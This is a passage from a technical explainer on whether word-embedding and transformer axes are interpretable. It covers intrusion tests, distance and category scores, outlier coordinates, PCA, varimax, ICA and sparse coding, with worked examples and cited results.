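Random guessing on 300 questions would get 20% right on average, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. The GloVe result is well within the range expected from chance, and the word2vec result is slightly outside it.

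On the raw GloVe axes, the workers agreed with one another more often than they would have by guessing. At least two of the three chose the same word in 76% of questions, and all three did in 22%. Random guesses among five words would give 52% and 4%. But the workers found the intruder in only 23% of questions, so a majority answer was right at most three times in ten. They may have agreed on other words because two or three of five unrelated words can happen to go together, and another can be the only name or the only verb. Agreement between judges is therefore no sign that an axis means anything, unless they agree on the intruder.

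Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, counted the two kinds of agreement separately. They trained word2vec vectors with 512 axes and tested both ends of each, which gave 1,024 questions. Three annotators found the intruder 31% of the time on average. All three agreed on the intruder in 90 questions and on the same wrong word in 120. Blind guessing would produce about 8 and 33. (The paper gives 8 for both, but there are four wrong words to agree on.)

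A score of 31% on this many questions is too high to be luck, so some of these axes did have related words at one end. But where related words lie close together, almost any direction will have a few related words at its far end. A test of whether the given axes are special should compare them with the axes of a randomly rotated copy of the same embedding, and neither experiment included one. Musil and Mareček did test the axes from principal component analysis, which rotates the space so that the first axis captures as much of the variation among words as possible, the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. With the language model GPT-3.5 as judge, word2vec's own axes passed 292 of the 1,024 questions and the rotated axes passed 274. On this evidence, the two sets of axes are about equally readable.

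When used as a judge, GPT-3.5 tended to choose words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček asked each question five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and required at least three correct answers. Independent random guesses would pass this rule only 6% of the time, so the model's scores are not directly comparable with the annotators' 31%. GPT-4, a larger model, passed 273 questions on the raw axes, so using a stronger judge did not reveal more meaning in them.

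The details of the procedure can greatly change the scores. *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding* (Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot, 2024) tested SPINE on French news with 19 master's students as judges, who found the intruder in 36% of cases, about half the rate in the English experiment. Each question had only four words, which should have made it easier, but the students could also answer that they were hesitating between two words or that all four belonged together. The vocabulary was also much larger (323,000 words), so rare words could reach the top of an axis. Intrusion scores can rank embeddings within one experiment but are of little use for comparisons across studies.

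### What the intrusion test misses

Suppose an axis sorted words perfectly by size. Its top four words might be "galaxy", "ocean", "mountain" and "cathedral", and the intruder might be "pebble". Many people would pick "cathedral" as the intruder, because it is the only one humans build. The axis would fail the test despite measuring a single property without error. Axes do better on this test when their top words are all the same kind of thing, but a graded property such as size or danger usually applies to different kinds of things.

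Subramanian and colleagues tested only the top of each axis. This suits SPINE, whose features are never negative, but raw embeddings also have negative values, and the sign of an axis is arbitrary. If the related words happen to have the lowest values, a test of the top end misses them. Testing both ends would include them, but it lowers the average score when only one end is meaningful. If every axis had one perfectly clear end and one meaningless end, the average would be about 60%, not 100%.

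The test also leaves out nearly all the words on an axis, so a coherent top four doesn't show whether the other 17,000 words are in a sensible order.

### Replacing the judges with distances

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Sun and colleagues proposed a score, DistRatio, that a computer can calculate. It uses the same top words and the same kind of intruder. For each axis,

ratio = (average distance from the intruder to the top words) / (average distance between the top words)

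and DistRatio is the average of this ratio over all axes. A value of 1 means that the intruder is no farther from the top words than they are from one another. Sun and colleagues used the top five words, and repeated the calculation ten times with different intruders. Raw GloVe scored 1.07 and the two versions of word2vec 1.09 and 1.12, while three methods that produce sparse vectors, with mostly zero entries, scored between 1.24 and 1.55. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, report 0.99 for GloVe, 0.98 for word2vec, and 1.25 and 1.28 for SPINE. (Their printed formulas swap the two distances, but the scores make sense only with the original definition.) These figures put raw vectors below sparse ones, as the human judges did.

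The four animals show a weakness of this score: a real property and an accidental mixture can get the same poor result. On the danger axis, the top two are the tiger and the elephant, and the horse can serve as the intruder. The horse is 3 away from the tiger and 1.41 from the elephant, an average of 2.21. The tiger and the elephant are 2.24 apart, so the ratio is 0.99. The tiger and the elephant are also the top two on the arbitrary "formidable" axis. With the horse as intruder, the ratio is still 0.99 because rotation doesn't change distances.

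This happens because DistRatio uses the axis only to choose the words, then measures distances across the whole space. A high score shows that the top words form a cluster. DistRatio misses an axis that sorts words correctly by a property if the words at the top are otherwise very different. It also evaluates the embedding using the embedding's own distances. If the embedding places two words close together for a reason no person would recognise, DistRatio still counts them as similar. Şenel and colleagues make this objection to distance-based scores in general.

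### Replacing the judges with lists of categories

In their 2017 paper, Şenel and colleagues instead used human knowledge that somebody had already written down. They took word lists from an educational website and turned them into 110 categories, such as metals, cooking and geography, with 91 words each on average. An axis scores well if words from one category crowd together at one of its ends. For a category of n words,

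score = 100 × (number of category words among the 5n most extreme words) / n

For a category of 91 words, this means looking at the 455 words at one end of the axis. If 11 of the 91 are there, the score is 12. This is repeated for both ends and all 110 categories, and the axis's score is the highest result. The embedding's score is the average over its axes.

An axis's score is the best of 220 results, so even random vectors score above zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a single category of 91 words would be expected to have less than one word among the 455 by chance, which gives a score of about 0.9. Random vectors averaged 5.1, because at least one category usually does better than 0.9 by chance. GloVe scored 12.0. Şenel and colleagues also built a space whose axes came from the categories themselves, and it scored 71.3, so the measure can reach high values.

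They describe GloVe's score as close to the random baseline, but it is more than twice the baseline, though still low. Random numbers have no clusters of related words, so this baseline can't show whether GloVe's axes are better than other directions in the same space. This question matters particularly for GloVe because its training rule, AdaGrad, might favour some orientations. A random rotation of the vectors would again be the right control.

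The average also hides differences between axes. Şenel and colleagues used a related measure of how far the values of a category's words differ from those of other words. They found that axis 2 distinguished the sciences, axis 45 mixed housing, rooms and sciences, and axis 6 had weak traces of many categories.

The category score examines both ends of an axis but keeps only the better result, so an axis with metals at one end and birds at the other scores no higher than one with metals at one end and nothing in particular at the other. The score also misses any meaning that has no word list. Şenel and colleagues removed groups that shared only a part of speech, such as verbs or adverbs, so an axis that separated verbs from nouns perfectly could score close to the baseline. Such axes may well exist. Sun and colleagues print some raw word2vec axes as examples without a consistent meaning, and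 one of these begins with "becomes", "died", "feels", "resigned" and "strained", which share no topic but are all verb forms.

### A low score does not mean an empty space

A score near chance shows that the given axes are a poor place to look for meaning, but it isn't evidence that the embedding lacks meaning. The rotated animal table still contained size and danger, even though neither had its own column.

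Subramanian and colleagues gave SPINE only the raw vectors, so whatever allowed people to find the intruder in 68% or 75% of cases was already in those vectors. They also compared cosine similarities with human ratings of word pairs from WordSim-353. The rank correlation was 0.67 for raw GloVe and 0.68 for raw word2vec, but 0.65 and 0.63 for the SPINE versions, so the embeddings with nearly unreadable axes matched human judgements slightly better. Subramanian and colleagues also point out that neighbouring words in the raw spaces form coherent groups.

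A simpler change to the axes can also help. When Musil and Mareček recombined their 512 word2vec axes using independent component analysis, a linear method, the annotators' score rose from 31% to 42%.

### What can single out an axis in a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, are an important exception to the rule that axes are arbitrary. A transformer carries a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) through many layers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. In theory, the coordinates of this running vector should also be arbitrary. Many models use a normalisation step called RMSNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard length. *ARO* (2026) explains that in such a model, every matrix that reads from or writes to the running vector can be rotated without changing the function the model computes.

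Trained transformers often have a few coordinates with extreme values. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed these to the optimiser Adam, which divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of that coordinate's usual gradient size. Suppose the first gradient is (3, 4). Adam's first step keeps only the signs, so the model moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in both cases because it follows the gradient itself.

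Later experiments support this explanation. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that computes its running estimates in rotated coordinates, and using it eliminated the extreme coordinates. *S2D* (2026) reviews other evidence, including the finding that extreme values are much rarer in models trained with stochastic gradient descent. Singh shows that Adam's steps don't depend on the choice of axes if it uses one step size for all coordinates. The newer optimiser Muon, which rescales a whole gradient matrix at once, doesn't depend on the axes either, but RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do. Knowing which optimiser trained a model therefore helps in judging whether its axes could be special.

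Nonlinear functions are another cause. Each transformer layer applies one to every coordinate separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), but if a rotation first turns the same vector into (5, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the effect on small image models by applying tanh along directions other than the usual axes. After training, the models' internal vectors lined up with those directions instead of the axes. Word2vec and GloVe apply no such function to the coordinates of a word vector. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that LayerNorm, an older normalisation step that also subtracts the average coordinate, breaks the rotational symmetry in a different way.

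These mechanisms can make an axis special without giving it a meaning a reader could name. The clearest case of an identifiable function involves word frequency. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) gave 50,000 passages to eight models and recorded the vectors in the last layer, from which the model predicts the next token. They called a coordinate an outlier if its typical size put it among the largest 1% of all values in that layer. They then set either the outliers or all the other coordinates to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the right token.

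| | outlier coordinates | accuracy of full model | without outliers | with outliers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
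| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Each layer has between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates, and removing the same number at random never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In the first five models, the outliers push the prediction towards common tokens. With only its outliers left, OLMo-2 predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages. In Pythia, the 36 outliers contribute about as much to the score of a common token as the other 5,084 coordinates together. They do so in nearly every context, so where "the" would be wrong, the other coordinates have to outweigh them. The other three models don't fit this pattern. Removing the outliers hardly affects OPT and Gemma, and Stable-12B loses much of its accuracy although its outliers favour no clear set of tokens.

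Setting an outlier coordinate to zero can do so much damage because it deletes the information held there. *QuaRot* (2024) describes how to eliminate outlier features without changing a model's output, by rotating the vectors and adjusting the model's weights to match. The information then remains as a direction spread over many coordinates. So the model depends on the direction, but that direction doesn't have to coincide with one of its axes. Macocco and colleagues traced the outliers to large weights in the last layer but did not test whether the optimiser had put them there.

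It helps to check an unfamiliar embedding for outlier coordinates before looking for meaning in it. A few very large coordinates can dominate dot products and cosines, and if they track word frequency, words may look similar mainly because they are about equally common. Plotting each coordinate against the logarithm of word frequency will show which coordinates vary with frequency.

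## Rotating the space to find readable components

Rotating the space changes no distance or angle, so a reader who can't interpret the given axes can choose others. The methods below choose them by a numerical criterion, such as how widely the words spread along an axis, without using the words' meanings. Statisticians call the resulting directions components, which people may then name.

### Principal component analysis

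Principal component analysis (PCA) puts as much of the variance as possible on the first axis, then as much of the remainder as possible on the second, and so on. It first centres the data by subtracting the average vector from every word vector. If the rows of X are the n centred word vectors, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix XᵀX/n.

For the four animals, the average vector is (0.5, 0), and the first component is (0.85, 0.53), which accounts for 72% of the variance. This direction is only 5 degrees from the arbitrary "formidable" axis and puts the animals in the same order: mouse, horse, elephant, tiger. Size and danger are correlated in this small sample, so the animals vary most along a mixture of the two. PCA would find the same direction in any rotated copy of the table, but a direction found this consistently can still mix several properties.

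*Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Zobnin, 2017) tested reproducibility by training fastText twice on Russian Wikipedia, with 100 axes each time. Zobnin scaled the vectors to length 1, rotated each embedding to its principal components (without centring), and compared the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each component. The leading components of the two runs shared many of these words, far more than the raw axes did. The later components matched poorly because their variances were almost equal. When two components have nearly the same variance, so does every direction between them, and tiny differences between runs determine which of these directions PCA returns.

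In published Russian embeddings, Zobnin found leading components for function words, foreign words, surnames and fairy-tale characters. One component of a model trained on Wikipedia grouped words from the site's discussion pages, so a readable component may reflect the text collection more than the language. Readable components are also a minority. In Musil and Mareček's test, word2vec's principal components did no better than its raw axes.

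### A score that no rotation can raise

Zobnin also asked which rotation makes the axes most interpretable, using a score that is simple enough for algebra. Write wᵢₖ for the value of word i on axis k. The score of the axis is

score(k) = Σ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ (wᵢ·wⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of words i and j. The score is high when words with similar vectors also have similar values on the axis. In the animal example, size scores 109 and danger 45. After the rotation, the "formidable" axis scores 132 and the other axis 22. Both pairs add up to 154.

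Zobnin proved that this total is the same under every rotation. To see why, add up the scores of all the axes, taking one pair of words at a time. For words i and j, the products wᵢₖwⱼₖ summed over all axes are simply the dot product wᵢ·wⱼ. The total is therefore

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

which is the sum of the squared entries in the table of dot products. Rotation doesn't change that table, so it can't change the total.

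A rotation can therefore raise the score of one axis only by lowering the scores of others. When principal components are computed without centring, the first has the highest score that any direction can reach (134.7 for the animals), and each later one has the highest score among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. (The paper's formula for the score of a single direction q should be the squared length of WᵀWq, but the maximum is the same.) A high score does not prove that an axis is meaningful, since the arbitrary "formidable" axis in the animal example scores higher than both real properties.

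The result doesn't imply that all rotations are equally readable. The score counts every word and uses only products of two values at a time, whereas a person reading an axis looks at the few words at its ends. Two sets of axes with the same total score can have very different words at their ends.

### Varimax and other rotations from psychology

Psychologists who apply factor analysis to questionnaires have long rotated the axes, because the first solution is usually hard to interpret. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, give an example from a survey about engineering. Before rotation, a question about defining problems had values of 0.76 and −0.39 on two factors, and the statement "Engineering fascinates me" had 0.67 and 0.63. After rotation, the question had values of 0.83 and 0.15, and the statement had 0.16 and 0.91. The first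 factor now clearly stands for problem solving and the second for interest.

Park and colleagues treated words like questions and minimised a criterion that Crawford and Ferguson had proposed in 1970:

(1 − κ) × word complexity + κ × axis complexity

Word complexity is calculated by multiplying each word's squared values on every pair of axes and adding up the products. A word with the values (3, 4) contributes 9 × 16 = 144. If a rotation turns it into (5, 0), it contributes nothing. Axis complexity is the same sum over pairs of words on each axis, so it is low when few words have large values on each axis. Several well-known methods differ in the weight κ, which is 0 for quartimax, one divided by the number of words for varimax, larger for parsimax, and 1 for factor parsimony.

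Park and colleagues applied these rotations to 300-axis embeddings of 306,491 words from English Wikipedia. They measured the results with DistRatio, which compares an intruder's distance from an axis's top words with the distances among those words. For skip-gram, DistRatio rose from 1.26 on the raw axes to 1.48 with varimax and 1.60 with parsimax. For GloVe, it rose from 1.10 to 1.29 with varimax. Factor parsimony, which ignores word complexity, made little difference (1.30 for skip-gram and 1.10 for GloVe), so most of the benefit comes from representing each word with few axes. The top words of one raw skip-gram axis were "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic", while those of a rotated axis were "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet".

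The two ends of the rotated axes had similar scores on average, but the two ends of a single axis rarely did. With parsimax, their scores had a correlation of −0.73, so an axis with a coherent group of words at one end usually had an incoherent group at the other. Where both ends were readable, they were not always opposites. One axis had "depends", "rely" and "focused" at one end and "on", "upon" and "onto" at the other, words that follow each other in text. It would be a mistake to read such an axis as a scale between contrasting meanings.

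Some rotations in this family are oblique, meaning the new axes need not be at right angles. They change the cosines between word vectors, which changes the embedding's results on other tests. For skip-gram, the correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.37 to 0.42, while accuracy on grammatical analogies fell from 65% to about 62%. Oblique rotations also gave a lower DistRatio than the corresponding right-angled rotations.

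### Whitening

Independent component analysis (ICA) centres the vectors, whitens them, and rotates them so that each component is as non-Gaussian as possible. Whitening finds the principal components and divides each by its standard deviation, so that every component has variance 1 and no two are correlated.

Whitening is not a rotation, because it stretches the space. That makes it useful for word2vec and GloVe, whose losses ignore stretching as well as rotation. Suppose that one embedding is X and another is XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and call their whitened versions Z and Z′. Both are linear transformations of the same data, so Z′ = ZB for some matrix B. Whitening makes both ZᵀZ/n and Z′ᵀZ′/n equal to the identity matrix I, and therefore

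BᵀB = Bᵀ(ZᵀZ/n)B = Z′ᵀZ′/n = I

Whitening removes all the arbitrary stretching and leaves only an unknown rotation. But it also changes the cosines between word vectors, which then depend on which words are in the table, since those words determine the variances.

### Why mixtures look more Gaussian than their sources

The last step of ICA relies on the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent quantities has a roughly Gaussian, or normal, distribution, even if the quantities themselves are far from Gaussian. For example, a single die lands on each number equally often, but the sum of two dice has a peak at 7, and the sum of ten is close to a bell curve. The values along an axis that mixes many independent properties should therefore look Gaussian, while those along an axis that isolates one property should not.

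Excess kurtosis makes this precise. For a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average fourth power minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian and large when most values are near zero and a few are extreme. Let s and t be two independent properties, both scaled in this way, and mix them as as + bt with a² + b² = 1. Multiplying out the fourth power and averaging gives

a⁴E[s⁴] + 6a²b² + b⁴E[t⁴]

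because the other terms average to zero. Subtracting 3, written as 3(a² + b²)², leaves

K(as + bt) = a⁴K(s) + b⁴K(t)

where K is the excess kurtosis. Take a property that 1% of words have and the rest lack, such as being about cars. Its excess kurtosis is about 95. An equal mixture of two such properties has 47.5, and an equal mixture of 300 has 0.3, which is almost Gaussian.

If the whitened vectors are a mixture of independent, non-Gaussian properties, the rotation that makes the components least Gaussian recovers those properties. FastICA, the usual program, starts from a random rotation and improves it step by step. Its standard measure of non-Gaussianity uses log cosh rather than fourth powers, which would let a few extreme words dominate. ICA can't help with vectors that are themselves Gaussian, because a whitened Gaussian cloud looks the same from every direction.

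This also explains how ICA can succeed despite Zobnin's result. On whitened vectors, WᵀW is n times the identity matrix, so every direction gets the same score, n². The score uses only products of two values, which no longer distinguish directions after whitening. Skewness (the average third power) and kurtosis still differ between directions, and ICA uses those differences.

In practice, ICA removes the correlations between components without making them fully independent. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) measures how far two components are from independence by averaging the product of their squares. This average would be 1 for independent components, but in a 300-axis skip-gram embedding it differed from 1 by amounts that varied from pair to pair.

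### What ICA finds in word embeddings

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to a 300-dimensional skip-gram embedding trained on 17 million words of text. The researchers named each component after the word with the highest value on it. "Ferrari" has large values on the components [cars] and [italian], "kurosawa" on [film] and [japanese], and "sushi" on [japanese] and [dishes]. These examples illustrate the idea but don't test it, because the researchers searched for words with high values on two chosen components.

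Their comparison of four kinds of whitened vectors is better evidence. The four kinds differ only by a rotation, so the distances between words are the same in each, and DistRatio can differ only because different words rank highest on each component. ZCA, the baseline, whitens the vectors while moving them as little as possible from their original positions. The last two rows of the table show how well the vectors work when all but each word's ten largest components are set to zero. An analogy counts as solved if the right word is among the ten best answers.

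| | ZCA | PCA | varimax | ICA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistRatio | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.57 |
| analogies solved with ten components per word | 10% | 13% | 18% | 37% |
| correlation with human similarity ratings, ten components per word | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

With all 300 components, every method solves 54% of the analogies and reaches a correlation of 0.45. Ten ICA components per word therefore retain most of the information used in these tests. Whitening itself slightly lowered both scores, which were 62% and 0.48 for the unwhitened vectors.

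Varimax is a form of ICA when applied to whitened vectors. It minimises word complexity, which for a single word with vector y is half of |y|⁴ − Σyₖ⁴. Rotation doesn't change the length |y|, so minimising complexity means maximising the sum of fourth powers. On whitened vectors, that amounts to maximising total kurtosis, a measure of non-Gaussianity. FastICA's higher score must therefore come from its different measure of non-Gaussianity or from a better search. The search does matter, since DistRatio rose from 1.42 after 100 rounds to 1.55 after 10,000.

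No people judged these components. Musil and Mareček had annotators judge ICA components, and the annotators still missed the intruder more often than they found it. Many components therefore remain unclear, even if ICA makes them clearer on average.

### Matching components between languages

If ICA finds properties that belong to the language or the world, separate runs on different languages should produce similar components. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for 50,000 words in each of seven languages. To match English components with Spanish ones, they computed the correlation between every English and every Spanish component across 11,965 translation pairs. They matched the two components with the highest correlation, then repeated this with the remaining components. The best matches included components for first names, ships and the sea, country names,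 plants and meals.

Picking the best of 90,000 correlations will always produce some that look good. But principal components matched much less well under the same procedure, so selection alone can't explain the result.

The researchers then tested translation from English into five languages. The table gives the average percentage of words whose top-ranked translation was correct. Least squares fits any linear map to known translations, and Procrustes fits a rotation. For ICA and PCA, the researchers used the known translations only to match components across languages. For the columns marked "distorted", they first rotated and stretched each language's vectors with a different random transformation.

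| | 157-language vectors | the same, distorted | MUSE vectors | the same, distorted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| least squares | 84.72 | 55.28 | 78.91 | 51.44 |
| Procrustes | 84.95 | 18.72 | 78.41 | 20.19 |
| ICA | 19.48 | 18.60 | 43.27 | 43.31 |
| PCA | 0.92 | 0.64 | 2.13 | 0.40 |

On the undistorted vectors, ICA does far worse than the supervised maps, but still far better than PCA and better than guessing at random among 50,000 words. Its two sets of components only needed reordering, whereas Procrustes had to fit a full rotation. The description of ICA as comparable to the supervised methods is true only for Procrustes on distorted vectors, because a rotation can't undo a stretch.

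ICA's scores barely change under distortion, as expected from the algebra of whitening. Its score on the MUSE vectors stayed at 43% even after random transformations destroyed their alignment across languages. This casts doubt on Yamagiwa and colleagues' explanation that ICA does better on these vectors because they came already aligned. A more likely explanation is that the MUSE vectors for different languages have more similar shapes.

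The experiment used translations to match the components, both in the comparison of seven languages and in the translation test, but not to find them. The adversarial method of Conneau and colleagues needs no translations for matching either.

### Which components recur

FastICA starts from a random rotation, so it can return different components each time it runs on the same vectors. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, ran it ten times on fastText vectors for each of English, Japanese and Chinese. They grouped each language's 3,000 components into 300 clusters and scored each cluster's quality. The score is the average correlation (ignoring signs) within the cluster minus the average correlation with components outside it. A score near 1 means that almost the same component appeared repeatedly across runs.

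The score exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. By this standard, well over half of the components in each language were not reliably reproducible. Anyone interpreting a component should first check that it reappears in other runs.

Li and colleagues took the 118 best clusters from each language and again used a dictionary to test which ones corresponded. They found 47 groups of matching components, 26 with all three languages and 21 with two. About a third of the components belonged to a group. The standard was looser for Japanese, since 54 of its 118 components had missed the 0.8 threshold.

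The matches are often closer in topic than in exact meaning. For example, an English component with the top words "boat", "sail" and "buoy" was matched with a Japanese one whose top words mean "fishing industry", "fisherman" and "whaling". Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched components were similar enough. Their agreement with one another was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The kappa doesn't show whether they accepted the matches.

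### Explaining a cosine, component by component

Readable components can show what makes two words similar, because the cosine of two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their values on each axis. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) illustrates this with GloVe vectors after ICA. The cosine between "ultraviolet" and "light" is 0.485. The two words have the values 0.535 and 0.554 on a component labelled [spectrum], and their product, 0.296, makes up about 60% of the cosine. The next largest contribution is 0.030, from [chemistry]. Principal components give the same cosine, but spread it over many small, uninterpretable products.

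The components can also separate the senses of a word. "Light" has a value of 0.230 on [boxing], presumably from weight classes such as light heavyweight. "Ultraviolet" has no large value there, so the component adds only 0.014 to the cosine between the two words.

Yamagiwa and colleagues decide which products are large enough to interpret by comparing them with those expected if each component value came from a normal distribution with variance 1/300, correcting for testing 300 components. For this pair, [spectrum] and [chemistry] pass. The resulting probabilities, as small as 10⁻³⁸ for [spectrum], shouldn't be taken literally, because ICA selects components for having more extreme values than a normal distribution would.

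### ICA in newer models

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies ICA to the internal vectors of three language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Ordinary FastICA often fails on such vectors. With a million vectors per layer, it settled on a solution in only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Liu and Han raised this to 10 by first scaling every vector to length 1 and by accepting a solution once 95% of its components had settled. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

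They then drew 50 settled components at random from each model, and annotators tried to label the stronger end of each. The annotators were highly confident about 127 of the 150 labels and found no clear interpretation for 8 components. The labels had to pass tests on new sentences. For example, a component labelled "after" had a value of −22.4 on that word in a sentence about playing outside after homework, but only −1.0 on "when" in the same position. A second expert tested the 127 confident labels on more sentences like these and judged 121 to be supported and 6 partly supported. This result is much better than ICA's with word2vec, but the procedures differ too much for a direct comparison. An annotator who can revise a label after each test has an easier task than a person who must spot an intruder. The audit also included no random directions, so it doesn't show how many of those would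 have received a confident label.

Liu and Han also applied ICA to the models' input embeddings, which assign each token one fixed vector, much like a word embedding. In Qwen, "king" and "queen" share a component for royalty. "Queen" also has large values on components for women and for the letter Q. The five largest components of "king" include one for the letter K but none for men. The two words therefore differ partly in spelling, rather than simply by a switch from male to female.

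Recent attempts do not always produce readable components. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) names the components of text embedding models by their top words. On a task that pairs English sentences with Finnish ones, the most prominent component had top words related to Finnish and translation. For two other datasets, the top words formed no clear category.

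### What the components leave out

ICA does not determine the sign or order of its components. Researchers usually flip each one so that its skewness is positive, which puts the long tail of extreme words at the top. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) uses a program for the travelling salesman problem to arrange components so that neighbours have similar top words. In GloVe, one stretch of components goes from Russia through Poland, Germany, France and Canada to Australia. *SCDTour* (2025) sorts components in a similar way and merges neighbouring ones to detect words whose meanings have changed over time. This ordering makes the components easier to browse, but a label such as "component 26" applies only to the run that produced it.

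A name based on a handful of a component's top words is a hypothesis about all the others, and it can change on a second look. Liu and Han's second expert narrowed the label "Scientific research, Citation" to the full stop at the end of a title in a list of references. Both labels fit the top examples, but the first would lead someone to expect the component to respond to any discussion of science.

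ICA also tends to find narrow categories, such as cars or country names, because its criterion favours directions on which a few words have extreme values and most are near zero. Liu and Han found the same tendency in language models, where the least Gaussian components usually depended on the fewest neighbouring words. Most concrete nouns, however, have some degree of size. If these values roughly follow a bell curve, the criterion would not favour a component for size, even if the embedding records size accurately.

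Rotation can't create more components than the space has dimensions. A 300-dimensional embedding yields at most 300 components, for a vocabulary that may contain hundreds of thousands of words. If the embedding encodes several thousand distinct properties, most of them must share components under any rotation.

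## Splitting the space into many sparse features

Most properties that a language distinguishes don't apply to most words. "Trout" is related to fish, food and rivers, but not to law or chess. Sparse methods use this fact to find more components than the space has dimensions. They learn a dictionary, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of directions called features, and approximate each word's vector as a weighted sum of the few features that apply to the word.

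### Why thousands of features can fit

In 300 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.06 in size (1/√300), so thousands of directions can be nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose each feature is a unit vector in one of these directions, and a word's vector is the sum of ten of them. Its dot product with one of the ten is 1 plus small contributions from the other nine, which partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.17 in size. Its dot product with a feature the word doesn't have includes only small contributions, so it is easy to tell which features the word has. If the word had 3,000 features, the contributions from the others would typically add up to about 3, too large for the 1 to be noticeable.

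The superposition hypothesis is the idea that neural networks store features in this way. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) argue that it may matter even more whether features exclude one another. They trained a small network to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. After training, each group occupied its own five dimensions, at right angles to the other group's, and the network lost only 6% of the variance. Vocabulary contains many groups of mutually exclusive features. For example, a name usually refers to only one country.

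### Sparse coding

In 2012 Murphy and colleagues introduced non-negative sparse embedding. As Subramanian and colleagues describe it, the method factorises a table of co-occurrence counts into word vectors that are sparse and never negative. It therefore needs the counts. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, start from finished vectors of any kind and minimise

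Σᵢ (|xᵢ − Daᵢ|² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁) + τ‖D‖²

Here xᵢ is the original vector of word i, the columns of D are the features, and aᵢ lists the word's weights on them. The first term is the error in rebuilding the word. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the error faster than it increases the penalty. The last term prevents the program from reducing this penalty just by making the features longer and the weights smaller.

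When there are more features than dimensions, the same vector can be written as a sum of features in infinitely many ways. For example, a plane might have three features at equal angles: fish (1, 0), music (−0.5, 0.87) and law (−0.5, −0.87). The word "bass", which can mean a fish or an instrument, might be at fish + music, which is (0.5, 0.87). Because the three features add up to zero, the same point is also 2 fish + 2 music + law, or just −law. The penalty rules out the longer sum because its weights are larger. But −law has a lower penalty than fish + music, because its total weight, ignoring signs, is 1 instead of 2. If negative weights are forbidden, fish + music has the lowest penalty.

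Faruqui and colleagues include a version that doesn't allow negative values. Subramanian and colleagues justify this rule by noting that people describe things by the features they have. For example, a description of Pittsburgh might mention its bridges and erratic weather, but not that it lacks a Statue of Liberty.

Rotating an embedding doesn't change its best sparse description, because the feature vectors can rotate with the word vectors, leaving the errors, weights and penalties the same. Stretching the space changes the errors, so it can also change the features.

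Faruqui and colleagues learned 3,000 features from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, and 91% of the weights were zero. The average word therefore had about 270 nonzero features, only slightly fewer than the original 300 numbers. The average score on one word-similarity test and six classification tasks rose from 76.2 to 79.4, although a longer vector also gives a classifier more features to use. When they used the non-negative version and replaced every nonzero weight with 1, the average was still 78.7. This suggests that the strength of a word's features mattered much less than which features it had, at least for these tasks.

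They also ran the word intrusion test, with three judges and 100 questions for each condition. The judges found the intruder 57% of the time on the original axes and 71% on the sparse features. (The paper's text calls this a rise in agreement, but its table lists these figures as accuracy, as does *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). Agreement between judges rose from 70% to 77%.)

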